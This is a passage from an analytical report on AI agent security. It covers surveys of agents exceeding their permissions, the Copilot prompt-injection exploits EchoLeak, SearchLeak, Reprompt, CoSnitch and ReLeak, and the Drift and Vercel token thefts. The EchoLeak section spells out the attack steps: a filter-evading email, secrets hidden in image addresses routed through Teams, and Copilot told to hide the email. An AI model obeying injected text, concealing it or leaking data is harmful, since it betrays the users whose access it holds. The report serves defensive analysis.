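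Of all respondents, 94% were confident but only 32.7% gave agents task-specific access, so at least 61% were confident without giving agents such access. The contradiction is a little weaker than it looks, because the 94% includes 45.5% who were only "somewhat confident", an answer that a manager who reviews access every quarter might honestly choose. Randolph Barr, Cequence's own head of security, suspects that respondents were thinking of compliance, where the company has a policy, people agree to follow it, and everyone assumes the agents are secure.

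Baron's survey found almost the opposite, with 74% agreeing that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, although only 21% agreed strongly. The two groups of respondents were similar, so the wording probably explains much of the difference. EMA asked leaders about their own agents, which gave them a reason to defend their work. The statement in the Aembit survey was about agents in general, so respondents could agree without admitting to a problem of their own. Either result is useful to a vendor, since EMA's suggests that companies are overconfident and Aembit's suggests that they know they have a problem.

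Vendors can also disagree about good practice. Okta is worried that only 34% of executives say their company always applies the same security controls to agents as to people. Oso cites a finding by CyberArk, another security company, that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged-access controls to both, and treats this as a danger because people hold so many unused permissions. Oso has the better argument on permissions. Applying the same standard of review to agents is sensible, but giving them the same access as people also gives them the 96% of permissions that people don't use.

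### What counted as an incident

The Cloud Security Alliance ran a third survey, for Zenity, which sells security for agents. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. The surveys have similar headlines but asked quite different questions. Teleport's was about AI in a company's computing infrastructure.

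| Survey and sponsor | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence (Mascellino) | 202 IT and security leaders at companies with 1,000 or more staff | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, near misses included | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
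| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit (Baron) | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Agreement that agents often get more access than necessary; no incident rate | 74% |
| Apprize360 for Okta | 292 executives, March 2026 | "AI-related security issues or close calls" in the past 12 months | 58% |
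| Eleven Market Research for Teleport (2026) | 205 infrastructure and security leaders, December 2025 | An AI-related incident, confirmed or strongly suspected | 59% |

EMA's 65% consists of 29% who reported measurable harm, such as data exposure or financial loss, and 36% who caught the problem before it caused such harm. TechInformed reports that just over a third knew of no such action and 1% were unsure. A near miss may be a good sign if a control stopped the agent. Okta's figure also combines problems with close calls, and it covers all AI, so it could include an employee who pasted a contract into a chatbot.

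The Zenity figure needs the most careful reading. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) defines the 53% as organisations whose agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Because only 8% said this never happens, Zenity's chief executive called scope violations "routine for 9 in 10". A violation can also be very mild. In one Cloud Security Alliance example, a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers emails one of them to request a quote.

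That agent could send the email only because its credential gave it broader permissions than intended. A scope violation of this kind is therefore often evidence of excess permission as well as of an agent misbehaving. With a narrower credential, the attempt would only produce an error message.

In the Token Security survey, every reported incident had a material business impact, and the figure for data exposure was 61%. If that is a share of the organisations with incidents, as the wording suggests, it is about 40% of the whole sample (0.65 × 0.61). These results are hard to reconcile with EMA's finding that fewer than half of the companies with an out-of-scope action suffered measurable harm. Token Security's respondents may have counted only incidents that caused harm, or the question may have led them to name a consequence.

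All of these figures are self-reported. A company with good monitoring will notice more incidents than one with none, so the most careful companies could report the highest rates. The sponsors also sell remedies for the problem they asked about. Aembit, Token Security and Zenity each helped write the questionnaire for the survey they paid for, although the Cloud Security Alliance did the analysis. Sample size is a smaller problem than who chose to respond. If EMA's 202 companies had been randomly chosen, its 32.7% would be accurate to within about 6.5 percentage points. But people willing to answer a survey about agent security aren't a random sample, and surveying more of them wouldn't fix that.

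### Do narrow permissions reduce incidents?

Only Teleport compares companies by how much access they give AI. Companies with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that limited AI to the privileges it needed for its task. Pitts (2026) says in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x", but the survey can't support that claim.

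Pitts's incident rates almost certainly include suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. Overall, 35% of respondents had a confirmed incident and another 24% only suspected one. Pitts also gives rates of 67% for companies that rely heavily on static credentials, such as long-lived keys and passwords, and 47% for those that don't, both well above 35%. Including suspected incidents could skew the comparison, because someone who thinks their AI has too much access is probably quicker to suspect the AI when something breaks. In some cases, the incident may also have come first and revealed that access was too broad.

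The systems in the narrow group may also have more access than they need. In the same survey, 70% said AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. If those respondents are the over-privileged group, the overall incident rate should be 0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17%, or 58.3%, close to the reported 59%. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that Teleport divided the sample this way. If it did, the "least privilege" group would include any system with no more access than a person, and people have far more than they need.

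Chance is unlikely to explain Teleport's 59-point gap, which would have a margin of error of about 12 points if the 205 respondents split 70/30. The amount of AI each company runs is a more plausible explanation. In a hypothetical case where every AI system has an independent 17% chance of an incident each year, whatever its permissions, the chance of at least one incident is 17% for a company with one system and about 77% (1 − 0.83⁸) for a company with eight. If companies with broad access also tend to run more systems, the whole gap could appear even if permissions made no difference.

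Another of Teleport's results fits this explanation. Companies that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest, and Teleport suggests that the confident companies have deployed more complex systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* also notes that Teleport defined AI in infrastructure broadly, including compliance automation, incident detection and chat tools for running systems. Many of the incidents may therefore not have involved an agent.

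Least privilege is still a reasonable idea, since a narrower token would have stopped the theft in the Pacman attack. But there is no good estimate of how much difference narrow permissions make across many companies. A better study would randomly assign similar agents broad or narrow permissions and use logs to count incidents per thousand tasks. It should also record how much data each incident exposed, because narrow tokens may make incidents much smaller without making them less frequent.

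### Can companies follow the advice?

The argument against the official advice is that companies want agents for the work the second rule excludes. In Baron's survey, 56% had agents working with internal applications and 37% with data platforms, and 73% expected agents to be very important or critical within a year. Agents need customer records to handle customer support and source code to develop software, so a company that withheld both would give up much of what it hoped to gain.

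Workers may also ignore a ban. Workers in Okta's survey were already avoiding an approval process that many found slow. Of those who used unapproved tools, 54% had shared internal messages with them and 39% had shared confidential documents. Some would presumably do the same with a banned agent, which would then have access to sensitive data under permissions that nobody in security had seen.

Narrowing permissions takes work too. Among Baron's respondents, 43% estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to ten days. At that rate, a company with 20 agents would need 20 to 200 working days, not counting the time to decide which records each agent needs.

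A company can't safely give agents sensitive data if it doesn't know which agents it has. In the EMA survey, 47% couldn't reliably list theirs. For them a rule against sensitive tasks makes sense, because they can't check whether an agent's access is as narrow as promised. Waiting also does less lasting harm than a leak, because a company that waits a year can still get most of the productivity gains later, but it can't take back customer data once someone has published it.

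Many companies already follow a softer version of the rule. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and required human review for riskier ones, while only 13% ran them fully autonomously. That is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on reviewers continuing to read what they approve after dozens of requests. When an agent exceeded its scope, only 11% of companies blocked the action automatically.

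Almost any company can follow the official rule against giving an agent unrestricted access, which mostly means some setup time and the occasional interrupted task. The other official rule, which limits agents to non-sensitive work, is too strict as a permanent rule for an ordinary business. Dana's renewal brief would break it, because the customer's contract and emails are confidential. But an agent limited to the data needed for the brief would expose far less than her present token does. If a company can enforce that limit, allowing the brief is better than refusing it and leaving Dana to connect her own agent.

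## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft by email

Companies buy Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, for jobs like Dana's renewal brief. It uses delegated access, so it can read whatever the person using it can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Since June 2025, security researchers have published several attacks that let an outsider exploit that access, the worst of which required the outsider only to send an email.

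### How Copilot answers a question

The model behind Copilot has no information about Dana's company from its training, so Copilot has to look things up. If she asks about parental leave, Copilot searches her mailbox, her stored files, her Teams chats and the company's internal sites. It does this through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to a company's Microsoft data. Copilot then sends the model her question and the passages that seem most relevant. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

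The search respects Dana's permissions. If she can't open the payroll file, Copilot can't use it to answer her. This protects against employees who use Copilot to look for files they shouldn't see, but it does much less against an outsider who emails Dana, because she has permission to read her own mail. If the search returns the company's leave policy and an outsider's email about leave, both pass the permission check. No permission rule covers whether the email's text may control what Copilot does with the policy.

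In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) draws a parallel with older software that amounts to the confused deputy problem again. The outsider can't obtain anything Dana couldn't open herself. But people can open far more than they use, and an attacker can write to whoever in the company has the widest access.

### EchoLeak

Ravia's team at Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack on this weakness and called it EchoLeak. In the public catalogue of software flaws it is CVE-2025-32711. In general terms it worked like this:

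1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with sections on many everyday topics, such as staff onboarding and leave. Each section repeats the same hidden request. The more topics the email covers, the likelier it is that one of Dana's questions will bring it up.
2. The email passes Microsoft's injection filter, a classifier that looks for instructions aimed at an AI. The attacker has worded the request as if it were meant for Dana and has never mentioned an assistant.
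3. Dana asks Copilot about leave. Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine company material.
4. Copilot follows the request. It picks the most sensitive item in front of it and writes that item into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft normally strips outside links and images from answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
5. Dana's browser tries to load the image. It may only load images from approved domains, so the attacker has used an approved Microsoft Teams address that fetches other pages on request. Teams contacts the attacker's server, and the secret arrives as part of the address.

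The email also told its reader not to mention the email, for "compliance" reasons, so Copilot left it out of its answer. Dana would have seen at most a broken image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't open the email or click on anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. The attack could then steal anything in Copilot's context, including the passages it had just retrieved and the earlier conversation. That is less than the whole mailbox, but the attacker could leave the email there until a question retrieved it along with more valuable data.

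Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own. That limit didn't protect the data, which left through the web page that displays Copilot's answers, a route that would not have appeared on a list of permissions.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began to fix it in April and finished in May, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, although Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a score of 7.5.

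No real attack using EchoLeak is known. Aim Labs wasn't aware of any affected customers, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed there were none. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because it runs the servers, and an attack would have left very few signs for a customer to find. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. It did work on a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it.

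### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", published a simple test for this kind of theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He says an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. All three conditions were present in the Pacman attack on GitHub and in EchoLeak. If the test is right, removing any one of them should have stopped EchoLeak.

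Without access to private data, Copilot would have little worth leaking if it were hijacked, but it would also be nearly useless, because people use it to ask about their own mail and files. A company can still block Copilot from reading some of that data. EchoLeak could not have leaked a file that Copilot was unable to read, and most of Dana's questions don't require the files that would do the most damage if leaked.

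If Copilot reads no untrusted content, the attacker's text never reaches the model. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and add outside ones only when the user asks. That would have protected Dana when she asked about leave. It does little for the renewal brief, which needs both the customer's emails and the company's own files, because she would ask Copilot to use both and the risk would return.

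If Copilot can't send data out, it may still follow the email's instructions, but the secret stays in an answer that only Dana sees. Of the three, this ability is the one users would miss least, since hardly anyone needs Copilot's answers to load pictures from a stranger's server. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases of this exploit, going back to April 2023, in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and an older Microsoft Copilot. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

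The test holds up on EchoLeak, but the third option is harder than it sounds because someone has to find every route by which data can leave. The approved list that Aim Labs worked through had dozens of entries. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. They kept looking and found one through Teams that required no action from the victim. Closing every route would also prevent only theft. An injected email could still make Copilot give Dana a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier.

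Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against the steps of the attack, and they too favour blocking the route by which data leaves. In their ratings, strict limits on the addresses a browser may load stop the theft, but labelling outside text as untrusted does not. The ratings are informed guesses, since Reddy and Gujral worked from public documents and ran no experiments. They also rate their own internal-sources rule as failing at the last step, although they say elsewhere that it would defeat the attack. Presumably they mean that the rule does nothing about images once an injection has got in some other way.

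### Attacks that need a click, and one that doesn't

*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes the next well-known attack, which exploited a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The attacker put instructions in a link to Microsoft's own site. When the user clicked it, Copilot followed them as if the user had typed them. Copilot had a safeguard against sending personal details to outside addresses, but it only covered the first attempt, so the instructions told Copilot to do everything twice. After that, the attacker's server could send new instructions based on the data it had already received, even if the victim closed the chat. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers.

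In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) used the same kind of link against Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches company data. When a user clicked the link, Copilot treated the link's text as an instruction and not just as a search query. Microsoft neutralised images in the answer only after Copilot had finished writing it, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list and would fetch a picture from an outside address to analyse it.

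In the demonstration, the attack stole the title of an email that contained a security code. A thief may be able to use such a code to get into another account. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although its numerical scores were lower than EchoLeak's 9.3. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US vulnerability database.

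A one-click attack like SearchLeak fails if the target doesn't click, but the click gives the attacker more control than a zero-click attack like EchoLeak. With EchoLeak, the attacker had to wait for Dana's question and take the most valuable data that came up. The SearchLeak attacker wrote the question, and so could send Copilot looking directly for security codes or salary files. Leaving outside emails out of Copilot's answers would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak, because SearchLeak's untrusted text arrived in the link.

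Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a third one-click attack, again on Copilot Personal. The researchers kept asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically, and its explanations revealed an undocumented setting that let a link do so. The attack could then read a Gmail account the user had connected to Copilot, including a password in the body of one message. In a separate test, a web page planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they would remain even if the user changed their password.

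The newest disclosure again involves email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot from Cato AI Labs, the former Aim Labs team under a new owner. As with EchoLeak, the email sits unread until an ordinary request to Copilot retrieves it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The closed environment running that code was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to. Cato knows of no use of ReLeak outside its own research, although Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls it a "campaign" in the headline.

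| Attack and date made public | Product | What the victim does | How the data leaves | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Image address, through Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | Clicks a link | Web addresses that Copilot opens | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicks a link | Image address, through Bing | By June 2026 |
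| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | Clicks a link | Web addresses that Copilot opens | August 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Image address, saved file link or code | September to November 2026 |

Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* covers another example, a spreadsheet with instructions in white text that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak recent emails after one click. In all these attacks, someone else's text directed Copilot while it was using the victim's access, and Copilot or the browser then contacted an outside server.

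### Microsoft's position and defences

Microsoft accepts that some injections will succeed. Microsoft (2025) calls the problem "an inherent risk" of modern language models, and in separate guidance the company tells developers to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to design systems that contain them. It has also described an attack much like EchoLeak, in which an email makes an assistant search for messages about password resets and leak them through an image address.

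One of Microsoft's two kinds of defence is probabilistic, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to work. Spotlighting, for example, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. It can put random symbols around the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the whole passage, and the model has standing instructions not to obey anything marked this way. Another probabilistic defence, Prompt Shields, is a classifier that Microsoft trains on known attacks. EchoLeak got past a classifier of this sort with an email worded as a polite message to Dana.

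Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers these where it can get them, but it says that reliably detecting an injection is still an open research problem. Its guarantees therefore apply to what happens afterwards:

- Administrators can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them.
- Microsoft blocks known exits, such as certain images and links.
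- For some actions a person has to approve the result. Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, for example, but the user has to send it.

Microsoft itself agrees that copying the user's permissions is part of the problem. It says that injection attacks rely on the application having the same access as the user, and that finer permissions can deterministically mitigate such attacks.

Requiring approval can also leave gaps. AIToolly's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, through skills that contained hidden instructions. Cowork was supposed to get a person's approval before sending a message, but it skipped this step when the message went to the user it was working for. The researchers used this exception as part of a method for stealing files, though it had probably seemed harmless because people can hardly leak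 data to themselves.

### Ordinary bugs or an unsafe design?

This record can be read as a series of bugs that Microsoft has fixed. Each attack depended on specific mistakes, such as a filter that missed one way of writing an image or a check that ran a moment too late. Varonis describes SearchLeak as "Classic bugs, new context" and notes that the technique of tricking a server into fetching an address is more than ten years old. Each attack also needed every step to work, so fixing one flaw could stop it. Microsoft makes the fixes on its own servers, so no customer is left running an old version, as happens with most software. Web browsers have had serious flaws every year for decades, and few people think companies should stop using them.

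The other reading is that an assistant with broad access to data is unsafe by design if it also processes text from strangers, and that bugs only determine how the data gets out. Willison argues this because language models can't reliably separate the user's instructions from a stranger's when the request and the email end up in one sequence of text. On this view, fixing the bugs leaves the cause in place, so researchers will keep finding new ways to get data out.

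Bing is the best evidence for the second reading. Copilot's list of approved image domains, which Ravia published in 2025, included Bing. A month later Microsoft (2025) said that when it fixes a reported flaw, it also looks for variants and protects against the general class of flaw. But SearchLeak sent data out through Bing a year after EchoLeak, and Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of the ReLeak routes did too. The two attacks may have used different features of Bing. Even so, three attacks in eighteen months sent data through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted, after Microsoft had good reason to check those services.

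Closing every exit is hard, even if Microsoft does an excellent job on each one. Suppose, for illustration, that Copilot has 30 possible exits and Microsoft has a 98% chance of having closed each one properly. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 30 are closed is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, which leaves about a 45% chance that at least one is open. The filters in front of the exits help, but an attacker can keep trying to get past them.

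The number of disclosures is weaker evidence, because more researchers are studying Copilot than in early 2025, and more scrutiny leads to more published flaws. After ReLeak, Cato said that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). But Cato sells protection for AI systems and Varonis sells data security, so both gain from alarming Copilot's customers. The lack of known victims counts in Microsoft's favour, though it would be more reassuring if such thefts were easier to notice. Varonis says the CoSnitch theft looked the same on the network as Copilot opening any other page.

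On balance, the second reading is closer to the truth. Microsoft already accepts half of it by calling injection inherent, and the remaining dispute is whether Microsoft can contain the results. So far, its containment has held only until another researcher tested it. "Unsafe by design" still goes a bit too far if it means that nobody should use Copilot, because an agent with only a few, strictly controlled ways to send data out could be reasonably safe even if it sometimes followed an attacker's instructions. But Copilot has to work with email, chat, search, shared files and code, so it will always have many ways to send data out.

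Because Microsoft fixes the flaws on its servers, customers also depend on how quickly it acts. EchoLeak took about four months from report to fix, Reprompt took 135 days based on BeyondMachines' dates, and CoSnitch took about eight months. During that time customers didn't know about the flaws and couldn't have patched them if they had. Ravia believed that no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak.

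Settings could, however, have limited what an attacker stole through EchoLeak. A company that had kept Copilot away from salary files and acquisition plans would still have been vulnerable, but the attacker could only have taken other data. Somebody has to find and label those files first, which is dull work and easy to put off. But it doesn't require knowing how the next attack will send data out, and Copilot can still read the customer emails and the contract that Dana needs for her brief.

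## Salesloft Drift and Context.ai: stolen tokens at AI suppliers

The attacks on Copilot all required a language model to act for the attacker. An attacker who has stolen an agent's credential can request the data directly, without going through the model. Companies often let outside suppliers of AI tools store these credentials, so one break-in at a supplier can expose many companies. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens stolen from Salesloft, the company behind the Drift chatbot, to copy its customers' data. In spring 2026, an attacker used a token stolen from Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work, to get into Vercel, a company that hosts web applications.

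### The theft at Salesloft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought the business in 2024. According to The Record, companies that use Drift typically connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, to track their dealings with customers. The connection depends on OAuth tokens, which Salesloft stored.

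Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* contains the supplier's notices about the theft, and Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account. Together they describe these steps:

1. Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows.
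2. The attacker entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other systems.
3. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
4. The attacker searched the exported data for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.
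5. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, including the refresh tokens, which renew access without a new login.

Salesloft has never fully explained how the attacker got from GitHub to AWS. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that the company also hadn't said how the attacker entered the GitHub account. According to a later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and then took secrets and code. A developer might give a coding assistant the same kind of token. The most likely explanation for the move to AWS is that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled GitHub could get into AWS too, as SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues.

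Cloudflare (2025), which runs security and delivery services for websites, published the most detailed account by a victim. Visitors to its website could contact the company through Drift. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August and spent the next few days counting records, studying how Cloudflare handled support cases, and checking how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August the attacker used a bulk export to copy the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

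Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, which stopped further theft, but Cloudflare's data had already been exported on 17 August. Cloudflare did not hear about the problem until 23 August.

Support cases are valuable to a thief because customers paste credentials into them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers use to control their Cloudflare services from other programs. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use. The theft of a credential that a chatbot company held for Cloudflare had therefore exposed the credentials of Cloudflare's customers, who may never have used the chatbot.

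### Which Drift customers lost data

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That is probably the best available figure, but people often drop "potentially" when they repeat it. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for example, says attackers compromised the applications of more than 700 organisations. Okta also used Drift, and the attacker tried Okta's stolen token but couldn't get in.

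Salesloft at first said that the theft hadn't affected customers who didn't link Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts (Google's package of business email, files and calendars). Google and Salesloft then advised customers to treat every Drift integration, not just the one with Salesforce, as potentially compromised.

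What each customer had connected to Drift still limited the damage. In the email theft, the attacker could get into only the accounts that someone had specifically connected, not the rest of the company's mail. Salesloft's main sales product was separate from Drift, and Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance there. Without that separation, the attacker might have found another large store of tokens.

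SpecterOps says that customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, although most probably saw Drift as just an approved Salesforce app. A company with excellent security around its own Salesforce account could still have lost its data because of how Salesloft handled a GitHub token.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

The Vercel breach began with an employee's use of Context.ai's AI Office Suite. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company launched the suite in June 2025 as a product consumers could sign up for themselves. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed.

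In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut the environment down. A month later, after hearing from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had also probably stolen some users' OAuth tokens and used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved into an internal Vercel environment and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys for other services. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026.

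Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that Vercel hasn't disclosed how the attacker got from the Google account into its other systems. A token that opens someone's mail and files doesn't normally let the holder log in as that person elsewhere. The attacker may have found a password in the mail or used a Google login that Vercel's systems accepted. The remedy depends on the method, because the first route would depend on what the token could read and the second on how Vercel's other systems trusted the Google account.

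How the attack began is also less certain than many accounts suggest. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that Lumma, malware that steals saved passwords and other login data, infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026 after the employee searched for Roblox cheats. Hudson Rock, which sells access to information about such infections, found corporate credentials in the stolen data and no record of any other infection at Context.ai. It therefore called the link to the breach "highly probable". Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed by Context.ai's statement, but that statement doesn't mention malware. The infection is a plausible start to the attack, and the dates fit, but neither Context.ai nor Vercel has confirmed it.

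### What the seller claimed

On 19 April, someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered to sell Vercel's data for $2 million. SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked* says the offer included databases, access keys, employee accounts and source code. The seller said it could become the "largest supply chain attack ever", meaning buyers could use Vercel's systems to attack the many companies that depend on its software. Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft* describes a sample with details of 580 employee accounts.

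Vercel has confirmed much less, saying that the attacker got into certain internal systems and read customer variables. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others checked the software packages Vercel publishes and found no tampering, which counts against the seller's biggest claim. The seller's sample, a staff list, could be genuine, since an attacker inside an employee's account might well find one, but it doesn't prove that the seller had the source code.

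The seller's claim to be ShinyHunters is also doubtful. The group reportedly denied any part in the attack, and CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* quotes a Google analyst who thought the seller was probably an imposter. The same analyst said the exposed keys were still unsafe.

According to Trend Micro, one Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is a single customer's account. If it is accurate, at least one key had leaked by 10 April, but it doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach then.

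### Variables marked as sensitive

Vercel let developers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented people from reading its value later. The attacker read only variables without this mark. Trend Micro says the setting was off by default, so developers had to turn it on for each secret.

Trend Micro also says that Vercel stored the unmarked variables unencrypted, but Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all customer variables in storage. Rauch's version fits Vercel's bulletin better, because the bulletin describes the attacker decrypting them. Encryption made little difference to the affected customers, because encryption in storage protects against someone who steals a disk, and this attacker was using systems that could decrypt the values.

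Vercel hasn't published the share of variables that had the mark. GitHub's experience with workflow permissions suggests it was low, since hardly any developers there changed a default that gave more access than necessary. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 of them stored in one place, though some would be harmless settings such as a language or a page title. Vercel has since announced "stronger defaults" for managing variables. It also warned customers that deleting a project is not enough, because a stolen database password still works afterwards.

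### One supplier's customers, or one employee's employer

The two thefts had different blast radii, and companies need different information to see each of them coming.

| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Who connected the AI product | Companies that used Drift | One Vercel employee, with a work account |
| Organisations exposed | More than 700, potentially | Vercel and some of its customers, and possibly the employers of other Context.ai users |
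| Known losses | Salesforce records, including support cases, and some email | Customer variables not marked sensitive |
| Main limits on the loss | The systems each customer had connected, and network limits at Okta | The "sensitive" setting, where developers had used it |

Drift was dangerous because it held so many tokens in one place. One break-in gave the attacker a way into hundreds of companies, which makes a supplier like this worth months of an attacker's effort even if no single customer would be. A Drift customer could at least have listed in advance which systems were exposed, because someone at the company had chosen Drift and connected it to them.

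A single token was enough in the Vercel case because of what the attacker could reach through one employee's account. Vercel's security team might not have known that the employee used Context.ai, and Vercel's customers had even less chance of knowing. Those customers could have reviewed every supplier they paid and every app they had approved without finding Context.ai, the app that exposed their keys.

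The lack of a business relationship can also delay warnings. Salesloft and Salesforce had a list of Drift customers to notify, although Cloudflare still waited six days to be told. Context.ai treated its office product as a consumer service, and in March it informed only one customer. When employees sign up on their own, the supplier may have no contact at the employer and no contract that requires a warning. Buying software through procurement doesn't prevent theft, but it produces a contract and a named contact.

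Vercel said in its bulletin that the compromise of Context.ai's Google app may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

Small risks add up when a company has many suppliers. For example, if a company has connected 40 outside apps, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of losing the company's token, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Removing ten unused apps lowers it to about 26%. That is worth an afternoon's work, but most of the risk remains, so it still matters a great deal how much data each remaining token can open.

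### Why the thief didn't need a password

Suppose Dana connects an AI tool to her work mailbox. She logs in with her password and a code from her phone (multi-factor login), then approves the permissions (scopes) the tool requests. The authorization server issues an access token, which lets the tool into the mailbox but may expire within an hour, and usually a refresh token. The tool exchanges the refresh token for new access tokens, so Dana doesn't have to log in again. This is convenient for any integration and nearly essential for an agent that works while she is asleep.

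From then on, the mail system checks only the token, not Dana's password or phone. Someone who steals the access token can use it until it expires. To renew it, the thief needs the refresh token and often a secret belonging to the tool, but the supplier has to store that secret too.

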